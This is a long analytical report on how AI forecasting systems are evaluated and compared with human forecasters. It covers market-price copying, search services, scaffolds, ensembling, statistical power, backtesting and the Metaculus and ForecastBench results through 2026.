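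## What a score mixes together: the model, its search results and the crowd's price

Correcting for difficulty makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show where a forecaster's accuracy came from. An AI system may have started from a price traders had already set, found better news than its rivals, or averaged the answers of several models. These are all legitimate ways to forecast well, but they make it hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the model itself.

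### The crowd's price

ForecastBench gives many of its entrants the market price along with each market question, so an entrant can get a respectable score by repeating that price. Dominus used 423,396 resolved forecasts to calculate what that score would be. In August 2026, a forecaster who copied every price would have had a Brier Index of 70.9%, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50%.

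ForecastBench also runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the crowd's price and once without. Across 30 of these runs, the price typically raised a model's index by about 16 points, from roughly 52% to 68%. The models without the price barely beat someone who always answers 50%. Copying the price unchanged would still have scored slightly better than the models that were given it. These models had no access to news, so the price was their main source of recent information. A system that can search the web would probably gain less from it.

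Most of the more elaborate systems were also less accurate than the market. Dominus tested 527 entries and found 442 significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests, which is needed because a few of 527 forecasters will look better than the market by luck.

The 442 figure is a little harsh because it compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, which was more accurate than the older price entrants received. Someone who copied the older price would score slightly worse than the due-date price, and over enough questions that small gap could become statistically significant. Copying the older price scored 70.9%, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard (75%) did no better.

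Two entries had better Brier scores than the market price, Cassi AI's system by 0.022 and the superforecasters' median forecast by 0.017. Each result would count as significant only if it were treated as the only test. Dominus argues that treating them that way is fair because other people had singled out these two entries before the analysis. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human standard since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out its system for ranking so high on the same leaderboard.

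The superforecasters also had the market price for all 90 of their market questions. One explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, argues that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or just repackage market prices. It cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, where 1 would be a perfect match. If a system's forecasts come mostly from the crowd, it is no great achievement for the system to match the crowd, or to match human experts who started from the same prices, because both sides of the comparison rely on the crowd's judgment.

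Copying the market price cannot explain a lead over the market, because ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment already subtracts the market's error. Improving on a good price is a skill in itself, and perhaps harder than forecasting from scratch, because traders have already used the obvious information. The results for the other 525 entries suggest that this skill is rare.

The circularity objection therefore applies strongly to a system's overall score on market questions, but only weakly to its margin over the market price. Even a real margin doesn't show how well the system would forecast without seeing a price. Many practical questions have no market, and a system that depends on prices may be much less useful for those.

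A close match with the price does not prove that a system copied it, either. On the many questions with a nearly certain answer, any competent forecaster will be near the market. On the rest, good forecasters who read the same news will often agree. The anonymous entry red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of its forecasts. This looks suspicious, but its makers have not published what they gave the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it used the price in the question, looked up a newer one, or reached similar answers independently.

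Good Judgment also cites a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, and in explaining one forecast it said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s.

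This is only modest evidence that the superforecasters are better. The Fed makes about eight such decisions a year, and the AI's forecasts came from a backtest. Moving from the low 90s to 100% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01 when the event happens, and would have worsened it far more if the Fed had held rates. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer. But the system's explanations are fairly good evidence that it was relying on the market.

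Tao and colleagues directly tested how a model uses a market price. In a trading simulation, they showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the price on questions it had also forecast without it. Gemini rarely copied the price. Its forecast usually stayed on the same side of the price but moved about halfway toward it. This improved its Brier score by 0.018 but left it 0.010 worse than the market's, so on average its remaining disagreement with the market made its forecasts less accurate than the price.

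One test mixed the average forecast of four models with the market price in different proportions. The market alone scored best, at 0.176, compared with 0.179 for a mix with 80% weight on the market and 0.189 for an equal mix. If the models' forecasts had contained much information that the price lacked, giving them a small weight should have improved the score. Earlier research by Halawi and colleagues found that such a mix could beat both the model and the crowd, so the result may depend on the questions and on how accurate the crowd is.

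### What the search finds

In most live tournaments, each system runs its own searches, so one may outscore another because it reasoned better or because it found more facts. Tao and colleagues separated the two by giving every model the same search results, saved while the questions were still open. Of their 150 questions, 144 had settled in time for scoring.

Of the four search services, Serper returns Google's ranked results, Tavily and Parallel select page content for language models, and Exa searches by meaning instead of by keyword. A separate language model wrote the same initial search requests for all four, plus up to two more for any service whose results had left something out. Even so, about four in five of the web addresses came from only one service.

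To compare the models, Tao and colleagues gave them all Tavily's results. To compare the services, they had Gemini read the results of each in turn. They hid any search result that showed the market price, so the models could not copy it. The Brier scores for the last forecast on each question were:

| Model, reading Tavily's results | Brier score | Service, with Gemini reading | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
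| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | Parallel | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | Exa | 0.213 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | Tavily | 0.218 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | Serper | 0.255 |

Changing the search service moved the score by up to 0.043, compared with up to 0.027 for changing the model. Every model scored worse than the market, which scored 0.176.

Each range depends on one poor result. Without Serper, the services are within 0.006 of one another, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the models are within 0.003. All four models also came out within about ten weeks of one another in summer 2026, and a comparison that included models from 2024 would probably have found much larger differences between models. These results therefore don't show that the search service generally matters more than the model.

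The experiment shows that a model's rank can depend on where its information comes from. When the researchers repeated the comparison with Exa's results, Claude improved significantly and nearly caught up with the others. A tournament that used only Tavily would have made Claude look clearly worse at forecasting. One of Claude's errors was to take undated pages about a football team's 2018 win as news about an upcoming game. Tavily gives no publication dates, while Exa dated 39% of its results, which may partly explain why Claude did better with Exa.

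Without search results, the four models scored between 0.258 and 0.300, all worse than always answering 50%. The questions were about events within two weeks, and almost all of the models' useful information on them came from the search.

Tao and colleagues also looked at why the models trailed the market. In about a fifth of cases, the models' Brier score was worse than the market's by more than 0.1, and these cases accounted for the whole gap. For each of these cases, the researchers had Gemini look for a fact that would have improved the forecast and check whether the models had seen it. Facts that were public but missing from the models' evidence accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as facts the models had seen but misjudged.

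The search results for one album contained first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Traders presumably had sales or streaming figures that the search services did not return. Misjudging facts could also hurt a model's score. One question asked whether the Panama Canal would handle more than 225 ships in a week. All the models read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so it would have had to run full. Three of them still put the chance at 43% to 60%, while the market put it at 6%.

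Gemini had the outcomes when it made these diagnoses, and a fact can easily seem decisive in hindsight. But another result supports the diagnoses. The models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market price but had only about half its discrimination. In other words, the forecasts were about as confident as the models' information justified, but the models had less information for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

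Metaculus's tests have not found that the choice of search service matters. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used the model DeepSeek-R1 but searched in different ways. The two best, which used Perplexity and AskNews, averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points per question, but the differences among the eleven could easily have been due to chance. In Metaculus's review of three seasons, the best service changed from season to season.

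These results contradict those of Tao and colleagues less than they seem to. Metaculus tested different services, and its estimates were imprecise. The margin of error for the best bot was about 5.5 points either way, and the range for AskNews overlapped with the range for a bot that did no research. Search almost certainly helps, so a test that couldn't detect that benefit may also have missed real differences between services.

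Using several search services may matter more than picking the right one. When Tao and colleagues' models lacked an important fact, another service had often found it. In Metaculus's survey of the fall 2025 season, prize winners used an average of 1.75 research sources, while the others used 1.00. The correlation between the number of sources and the total score was 0.42. But total scores also reward bots for answering more questions, and people who connect several sources may also build their bots more carefully. In spring 2026, when Metaculus used average scores instead, the correlation was only 0.19, which could be due to chance.

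### The program around the model

Metaculus enters its own bots in each tournament and has given them nearly the same short prompt since 2024. In spring 2026 it ran 65 of these bots with different models. Comparing them with one another shows which models forecast best with that prompt, and comparing them with the entrants' bots gives a rough idea of how much a better scaffold adds.

The simple bots used to be hard to beat. One came first in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second of 96 in the next quarter. The best simple bot came 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, the first season in which Metaculus had no bot in the top ten. Metaculus concludes that scaffolds have improved. Most of the decline happened between the middle of 2025 and that fall, since the fall and spring ranks are both about 10% of the way down the table.

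Scaffolds helped even in early 2025. Metaculus reported that a hobbyist's bot using only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came eighth in the first quarter, while Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot came 44th, second to last. But most entrants were then using cheaper models than the best available, so Metaculus could do well with a simple program and a better model. By the fall, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered its survey were using a leading model. Metaculus no longer had that advantage, and it found that the scaffold made much more of a difference.

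That fall, the five best bots with scaffolds built on GPT-5 beat Metaculus's simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. With the same simple program, models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the five bots' leads equaled about six months to a year of model progress, and Metaculus put the value of a good scaffold at around nine months. That estimate probably overstates what a typical good scaffold adds, because the five bots finished at the top partly through luck.

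The spring 2026 comparison is harder to interpret because Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season, while entrants could switch to newer models. Metaculus's best bot used GPT-5.1, but nine of the ten highest-placed entrants who answered the survey used GPT-5.4, so some of their lead may have come from the newer model. However, newer models don't always score higher. With Metaculus's prompt, GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

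Even with a fixed prompt, the tester has to choose how long the model reasons before it answers. Metaculus tested eight models at two reasoning settings, and every model scored better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance only once in 256 tries. They were not fully independent, because the models all answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at the high setting and 4.6 at the standard one, and that 6.7-point difference is as large as the benefit of some of the scaffolds.

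Finding out which parts of a scaffold help is much harder. In the fall 2025 survey, prize winners who capped their bots' most extreme probabilities scored better than those who didn't, with a correlation of 0.48. Calculating how often similar events had happened also seemed to help, with a correlation of 0.38. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, both correlations were close to zero. The fall figures compared winners only with one another, so the two analyses covered different groups, but the change is still a good reason not to copy a winner's methods one by one.

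The spring survey compared 33 features of bots with the average scores of up to 42 bots. Four correlations were significant when tested individually, though chance alone would produce one or two. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation was with using GPT-5.4 (0.42). Another of the four was with checking similar questions on Metaculus or prediction markets (0.34). If that effect is real, Metaculus's tournaments also reward bots for using the crowd's judgment, even though Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts.

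Controlled experiments give firmer results. Metaculus fitted a formula to the gap between bots' past probabilities and what had happened, then used it to correct their forecasts. This improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 without any change to the model. Tao and colleagues varied how Gemini got earlier information when it forecast the same question repeatedly. It scored 0.218 with its own notes from earlier forecasts and 0.249 when it instead had to search all the earlier evidence by keyword. That difference was larger than the one between the best and worst models.

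The notes could also make forecasts worse. Before the Norwegian central bank's decision in September 2026, the models kept emphasizing lower inflation in their notes, and all four lowered their estimates of the chance of a rate increase. The market moved the other way, and the bank raised rates.

### Why averaging helps up to a point

Many scaffolds run several models, or the same one several times, and average the forecasts. The benefit follows from the algebra of squared errors. If p̄ is the average of several forecasts pᵢ and o is the outcome, then

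(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the forecasters' average Brier score, and the second is how much they disagree. The combined forecast therefore always scores at least as well as its members do on average, and the more they disagree, the bigger the improvement.

Suppose one bot gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 80%, and the event happens. The bots score 0.16 and 0.04 (lower is better), an average of 0.10, while their combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The second bot does better than the combined forecast on this question. But if the bots swap forecasts on the next question and that event also happens, each bot averages 0.10 over the two questions, while the combined forecast still averages 0.09.

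Averaging the bots' forecasts helps only if they make different mistakes. In Tao and colleagues' test, the average of the four models scored 0.219, no better than the best single model. All four had read the same search results, so a missing fact skewed all four forecasts in the same direction. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, included xAI's model Grok partly because its errors tend to differ from the other models' errors.

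Adding bots to a team also stops helping when the new ones are much worse. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the Pros had not answered, then combined the best ones into teams of different sizes and compared them with the Pros. In spring 2026, the top bot alone trailed the Pros by 4.5 points per question, and teams of two to ten trailed by about 2. Beyond ten, the results got worse until they leveled off at around 50 bots.

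That summer the difference was larger. Wilson reports that the ten best bots trailed the Pros by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus combines forecasts by taking the median, the middle forecast when they are sorted. In a team of 274, the ten best bots have little influence on the median, which depends mostly on the mediocre majority's forecasts.

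The highest score in spring came from a team of four, but the differences among teams of two to ten were well within the range of chance, so there is no particular reason to prefer a team of ten. The best size depends on how quickly quality declines down the rankings and how much the bots differ. In the spring survey, bots whose makers averaged several forecasts scored slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.19. This is weak evidence against averaging, because the result could be chance and those bots also differed in many other ways.

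The published gap between bots and Pros is therefore based on the combined forecasts of ten separately built bots. The top bot alone would have given somewhat worse forecasts. The comparison is still fair, since Metaculus combines the ten Pros' forecasts in the same way.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Tao and colleagues make the cleanest comparison of models, because they give every model the same evidence and instructions and show none of them the crowd's price. Their test measures how well a model weighs evidence that somebody else has found. It doesn't measure how well a model decides what to search for, which is a large part of forecasting, since their results suggest that finding facts matters more than interpreting them.

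Metaculus's model leaderboard is a good compromise for tracking progress. The models forecast live questions with the same prompt and current news, so most of the improvement from one model to the next should come from the model itself. But one prompt may suit some models better than others, and the leaderboard doesn't measure how well a model would do if it planned its own research.

ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard includes only forecasts made without the market price. This rules out copying the price from the question, but most developers would not choose to forecast without it. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire this leaderboard. If it does, ForecastBench could still show how much of a score comes from the price by continuing to run its own models with and without it. Dominus also recommends marking on the main leaderboard the score a system would get by copying the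 price, so that readers can see at once which systems improve on it.

ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard and Metaculus's bot tournaments, which allow almost any method, are the better tests of how well AI can currently forecast. ForecastBench entrants can use tools, extra information, specially trained models and combinations of models. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. When such a system does well, its developers can claim that the whole system forecasts well, but they can't credit any one model in it. The same model could do much worse in a simple chatbot without the searches or the market price.

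## Why the verdict comes slowly and how many questions it takes

A live tournament is slow partly because the organizers have to wait for the questions to resolve. They also need many questions, because much of the score on any one question is luck. Even if every question in a small contest resolved tomorrow, there could still be too few to show who forecasts better.

### Waiting for events

A new model may wait up to two weeks for the next set of ForecastBench questions. It typically gets a preliminary rank about ten days after it answers and appears on the main leaderboard after 50 days. Bastani and colleagues found that it takes 50 days to estimate performance reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5 first took part on August 31, 2025, and was due on the leaderboard on October 20.

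The preliminary rank is less secure. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By April, as more questions resolved, three of them had dropped below the superforecasters. Good Judgment attributed the change to noise in a small sample. The Forecasting Research Institute says its analysis suggests that early results are robust. Both may be right, since the overall order can be fairly stable while models that score close to the superforecasters move above and below them.

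A Metaculus season takes much longer. The spring 2026 tournament began on January 7, and some of its questions resolved in May. Wilson published the comparison with the Pros on September 2, almost eight months after the start, though the last few months were spent on analysis rather than waiting for events. Metaculus's model leaderboard is quicker because Metaculus adds a model once it has made enough forecasts. However, it only covers models running on the standard prompt.

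Developers replace their models faster than this. In August 2026, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash three weeks after 3.6 Flash, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), so 3.6 Flash had a successor before it could have reached ForecastBench's main leaderboard. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash before September 14, when Tao and colleagues began saving search results for their study. Most of the leading spring bots whose makers answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol by the end of the month in which Wilson published the results.

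### How much of a score is luck

Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, and the Pros forecast 60% while the bots forecast 50%. On Metaculus's head-to-head scale, the bots lose 18 points if the event happens and gain 22 if it doesn't. Over many such questions, they lose an average of 2 points per question but outscore the Pros on 40% of them. The scores vary by about 20 points from question to question, ten times the average difference in skill.

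The real results from spring 2026 had a similar pattern. The bots' average score against the Pros was −1.25 over 99 questions, and Metaculus gave a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points either way, which is 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error is about 1.82. Since the standard error is the spread of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, the spread is

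1.82 × √99 ≈ 18 points per question

The number of questions needed to confirm a true gap of d points, when scores have a spread of s, is roughly

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, and 0.84, for 80% power. Power is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists. With the spring spread, the formula gives:

| True gap (points per question) | Questions needed | Seasons of 99 questions |
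|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 100 | 1 |
| 2.5 | about 410 | 4 |
| 1.25 | about 1,650 | 17 |
| 0.26 | about 38,000 | nearly 400 |

A single season has only about a one in ten chance of detecting a gap of 1.25 points. At three seasons a year, confirming a gap that size would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed completely by then. Confirming a gap of 0.26 points, the size of the summer's, would take over a century.

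The verdict was much easier to reach when the bots were worse. In the second quarter of 2025, they trailed by 20 points. Scores varied more that quarter, by about 42 points per question, but around 35 questions would still have been enough for a verdict, and Metaculus had 93.

The summer 2026 result was closer to zero than the spring one but less precise. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The bots' one-point improvement between the two seasons could also easily be luck (p = 0.784).

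One season was still enough to show that the gap between the teams had become much smaller, though not which team was ahead. The spring interval makes a Pro lead of more than about 5 points unlikely, and the Pros had led by 20 a year earlier. Which team was ahead may not matter for most practical purposes, since a gap of 1.25 points means one team typically gave the actual outcome a probability only about 1% lower than the other did.

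### Questions that share a cause

These calculations assume that each question is a separate test. Suppose a tournament asks about the oil price, the price of gasoline, an airline's shares, inflation and an interest rate decision. If a war raises oil prices and the bots underestimated that risk, they may do badly on all five.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of questions. If n questions come in groups of m, and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

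n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 300 / 2.2, or about 136 questions. If the Pros' questions were correlated in the same way, confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take about 3,600 questions instead of 1,650.

The relevant correlation is between the teams' score differences from question to question. A shock to oil prices biases the comparison when one team disagrees with the other in the same direction on all the oil questions. If both teams give the same forecasts on those questions, the shock affects their scores equally.

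Adding questions on the same topics soon stops helping. The 300 questions in the example cover 60 topics. With fifty questions on each topic, the 3,000 questions would count as only about 190 independent ones. The effective number could never exceed 60 / 0.3 = 200, however many questions the organizer added. Only new topics, or new periods in which different things happen, can raise that limit.

### The luckiest of many entrants

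Luck affects who wins more than it affects a comparison between two teams chosen in advance, because the winner is partly selected for being lucky. In spring 2026, the average scores of the ten highest-ranked bots typically had a standard error of about 2.3 points. If all 173 bots had been equally skilled and their luck independent, the luckiest would still have finished about 6 points above the overall average.

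GreeneiBot2 won with an average of 18.9 points, far more than luck alone would explain, but its place among the leaders is much less certain. The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9, each with a margin of error of roughly 4 to 6 points either way, so luck could account for most of their order. The bot manticAI came fourth over the whole season but only ninth among bots on the 99 questions that the Pros also answered. Comparisons between two bots are somewhat more precise than their separate margins suggest, because both forecast the same events.

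The risk grows with the number of entrants. If all 274 bots in the summer tournament had been as good as the Pros, and each had been tested separately, about seven would have appeared significantly better by chance. A headline saying that the best of those seven was better than the Pros would be wrong, even though the test was valid.

A winning score usually overstates the winner's skill, and the winner's score the next season is a better guide. The remedy is to choose entrants on one set of questions and judge them on another, as Metaculus does when it picks its bot team using only questions that the Pros did not answer. The Metaculus Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck affects its results even more. This is why Astral Codex Ten treated an AI system's third place, behind two people, as a statistical tie.

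### Shorter deadlines and more questions

The simplest way to get results sooner is to ask about the near future. But a good score on such questions is weak evidence of skill at longer forecasts, which need more judgment about how a situation will develop. Good Judgment makes this objection to Metaculus's results. Short questions are also not always easier. In the study by Tao and colleagues, Gemini's Brier score was 0.057 worse on questions with two to five days to run than on those with ten to fourteen, although there were only 21 of the shorter questions and they may have been harder for other reasons.

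Metaculus's two-week MiniBench contests have about 60 questions each. The leading bots' Peer scores in spring varied by around 40 points from question to question, so an average over 60 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points. One contest is therefore enough to identify a broken or very weak bot, but not to choose between two good ones. A bot maker could combine eight contests to get about 480 questions, but would have to keep the bot unchanged for four months.

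ForecastBench's software can produce far more questions, but many are closely linked, such as those about the same statistic on different dates, so extra ones soon add little information. The generated questions are good for quickly finding large differences between models on subjects with regularly published figures.

### Scoring before the outcome is known

A market price can stand in for an outcome that is still years away. Suppose two forecasters give an event 60% and 50%, and the market price later settles at 70%. The squared distances from the price are 0.01 and 0.04, so the first forecaster leads by 0.03. If 70% is the right probability, that is also the first forecaster's expected lead on the Brier score. Scored on the actual outcome, the first forecaster would be ahead by 0.09 if the event happens and behind by 0.11 if it doesn't. Scoring against the price avoids the wait and removes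 much of the luck.

Scoring forecasts against the market's latest view works only as well as the market does. A forecaster who is right when the market is wrong gets a bad score, so this method can never show that an AI system forecasts better than the market's latest view.

A fairer version tests whether a forecast predicts where the price will go next. Tao and colleagues simulated betting $1 on the side a model favored whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points, then selling at the next collection, normally two days later. All four models lost money, three of them by a statistically significant amount. The losses were smaller when the researchers held the bets until the questions settled, but the models still showed no edge over the market.

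Another approach, which needs no price, is to check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. A forecaster who gives Donald Trump a 50% chance of winning an election and everyone else a combined 70% has made a mistake, whoever wins. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automatic test from ten consistency rules. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another applies to conditional forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of an early election, and a 50% chance that the government would lose it, must give a 20% chance of an early election that the government loses.

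They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event a 50% probability and its opposite 60%, the trader can make about one cent in a simulated market with a $1 subsidy. They counted any violation at least that large as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the test of opposites more than half the time.

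To find out whether consistency goes with accuracy, they compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that had already resolved. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more consistent forecasters were always the more accurate ones:

| Measure | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
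| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional test did much better than the exam, which suggests it measures something more specific than general ability. The test of opposites was useless on the news questions. All the results come from a few models from 2024, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations may not hold for newer models.

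Forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who answers 50% to every question never breaks the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to obey particular rules, the forecasts followed those rules more closely but were not reliably more accurate. So if a developer trained a model to pass the consistency checks, the checks could no longer be a useful measure of its skill.

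A bot may still benefit from a similar technique, in which the model considers related outcomes together. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how the winner of Metaculus's tournament in the last quarter of 2024 used it. When asked whether the economy would first shrink in the fall, the winner's model also considered winter and summer. We can't tell from one win whether the technique was the reason for it.

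Consistency checks are most useful for questions that won't resolve for years. The 2024 study includes 3,000 checks on questions that resolve no later than 2028. These checks can already show whether a forecaster's answers contradict one another, but nobody will know whether the consistent forecasters were right until the questions resolve.

### Replaying events that have already happened

Backtests avoid the wait, and recent ones try to recreate the information available at the time. Bench to the Future, which Wildman and colleagues released in 2025, stores an average of 20,000 documents for each question, so a bot can do its research offline and get a score immediately. Tao and colleagues consider it a weakness that the bot finds these fixed pages through today's Google search, whose ranking can change.

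*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays three months of news day by day. The simulation starts on December 24, 2025, with an archive of about 7 million articles, and adds each day's articles when the model reaches that day. The model can search the news, revise its forecasts on 330 questions, and receive the answers as the questions resolve. The questions have no answer options, so the model has to generate possible answers and give each a probability. A perfect forecast scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1.

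GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer correct on 25% of the questions. Several models scored below zero, worse than if they had made no forecasts. With an improved scaffold, the open models scored above zero. Testing that scaffold in a live tournament would have taken another season with different events, and it would have been hard to tell whether the scaffold or the events had changed the scores.

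Replaying past events removes the wait, but luck can still affect the results. Goel and colleagues ran each model three times, which averages out the model's own randomness, but every run covered the same events. More runs would not reveal whether GPT-5.5 happened to suit the first three months of 2026. The comparison also depends on GPT-5.5's stated training cutoff of December 2025, which leaves almost no safety margin because the first questions resolved on January 1. The researchers wrote the questions from Al Jazeera articles after the events, so the wording may contain clues to the outcomes.

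Newer models can be tested on fewer past questions. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) began with 120 past questions and, for each model, removed those that opened before its cutoff. The published percentages imply that this left 118 questions for the older GPT-4o but only 55 for GPT-5.4. With search, GPT-5.4 got 67% of its questions right, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way because the sample was so small.

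One solution is to keep making new questions. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built software that can generate and settle questions for any past date, so they can move the test forward as models' training cutoffs advance. The first release has 287 questions. On the 54 that also appeared on Polymarket, the best three systems scored slightly better than the market, but that is far too few questions to establish such a small lead.

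A completely safe test of a new model needs events from after its release, which is why Tao and colleagues did not rank GPT-6.1 Sol. Replay therefore does little to speed up the verdict on a new model. It saves much more time when researchers use a model they already have to compare prompts, search tools or ways of keeping notes. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses filtered replay for quick experiments and FutureX's live leaderboard as a further test.

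### What slow feedback means for training

Many AI systems improve by practicing on tasks with quick, clear answers, such as writing programs that either pass their tests or fail. A forecast may take months to resolve, and its single outcome can be misleading. If a model gives an event a 90% chance and the event doesn't happen, training penalizes the model even if 90% was exactly right. There are also few similar events over which the luck could average out. Lee and colleagues call this the problem of noisy and sparse data, but they think large-scale training is now worth attempting, partly because Turtel and colleagues reported improvements from training on outcomes.

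A model can also easily get a yes-or-no question right for bad reasons. If 80% of a season's questions resolve No, it can get a good reward by leaning toward No without learning anything about the events. Lee and colleagues suggest also rewarding the model for its answers to smaller questions along the way. To get more training data, they propose using past events that the model remembers poorly and invented alternatives to real events.

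The order of training also matters. If a model learns who won an election and then practices on who would win the primaries, the first answer gives away part of the second. Sorting the events by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues explain in their paper on pitfalls that the model then practices only short-range forecasting. By the time it practices on a June event, it has already learned what happened in May.

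Replaying past events can supply outcomes much faster, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides such events with immediate feedback and no market prices in the prompt. But leaks do more damage in training than in testing, because a model that keeps finding the answer in its search results may learn to look for it instead of forecasting. According to Lee and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues relied on the search service Exa to prevent such leaks. Tao and colleagues later tested date filters, and Exa did worst. A date filter alone is poor protection, though this result does not show that Turtel and colleagues' training was contaminated.

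Slow feedback also affects developers who only want to adjust a prompt. If the scores of two versions of a bot differed from question to question as much as the bots' and Pros' scores did in spring, confirming a 2-point improvement would take about 650 questions, more than two full seasons' worth. Few bot makers can run such a comparison, so Metaculus warns that some of the advice they gave after the spring season probably reflects common misperceptions.

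## How AI systems compare with the best human forecasters

In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was significantly less accurate on yes-or-no questions than the human crowd's median forecast, and not significantly different from always answering 50%. Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park entered it in a three-month Metaculus tournament with 843 participants and reported the result in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023). The questions covered large technology companies, American politics, disease outbreaks and the war in Ukraine. A year later, superforecasters still beat every model on the 200 ForecastBench questions that both had answered.

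By late 2026, the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters in Metaculus's bot tournaments, the Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench. But the three contests chose their human forecasters in very different ways, so "close" means something different in each.

### Six seasons of bots against Pros

Metaculus has compared a team of its best bots with a team of its Pros in six seasons. On its head-to-head scale, a negative score means that the bots did worse:

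| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is a calculation from the p-value that Wilson gives for the summer. The others are Metaculus's own.

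The bots seemed to fall further behind until the middle of 2025, but as Metaculus pointed out at the time, the intervals overlap so much that the true score could have been about −15 throughout. The bots were probably improving during this period. Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot, which changed little, fell from 4th of 55 in the first of these seasons to 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and then 82nd of 96, most likely because its competitors improved.

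The Pros were probably improving too. They had practiced together for a year and had better AI tools for their research, although the ones Metaculus asked said learning to work as a team had helped them more. The AI systems are therefore being compared with experts who can use AI themselves, which is a harder standard than people working without it.

The improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 was almost 19 points, about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Metaculus ran a bot tournament in fall 2025, but the series has no comparison with the Pros for that season, so it doesn't show how quickly the bots caught up.

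The bots improved on every type of question. According to Metaculus, their score rose from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, and from −23.2 to 3.5 on numeric questions. On the 72 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions in spring, where a bot could gain nothing from a spiky "porcupine" forecast, the Pros led by about 2.8 points. This lead is larger than their overall lead of 1.25 points but could still be due to chance.

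### Why a statistical tie does not prove equality

The Pros' lead was not statistically significant in spring or summer 2026, which means only that luck could explain it. The same was true in the fourth quarter of 2024, when the Pros led by 8.9 points and the interval just included zero. That quarter had too few questions to confirm a lead of that size. Calling the teams equal would have been a mistake, because the Pros won clearly in the season before and in the two seasons after.

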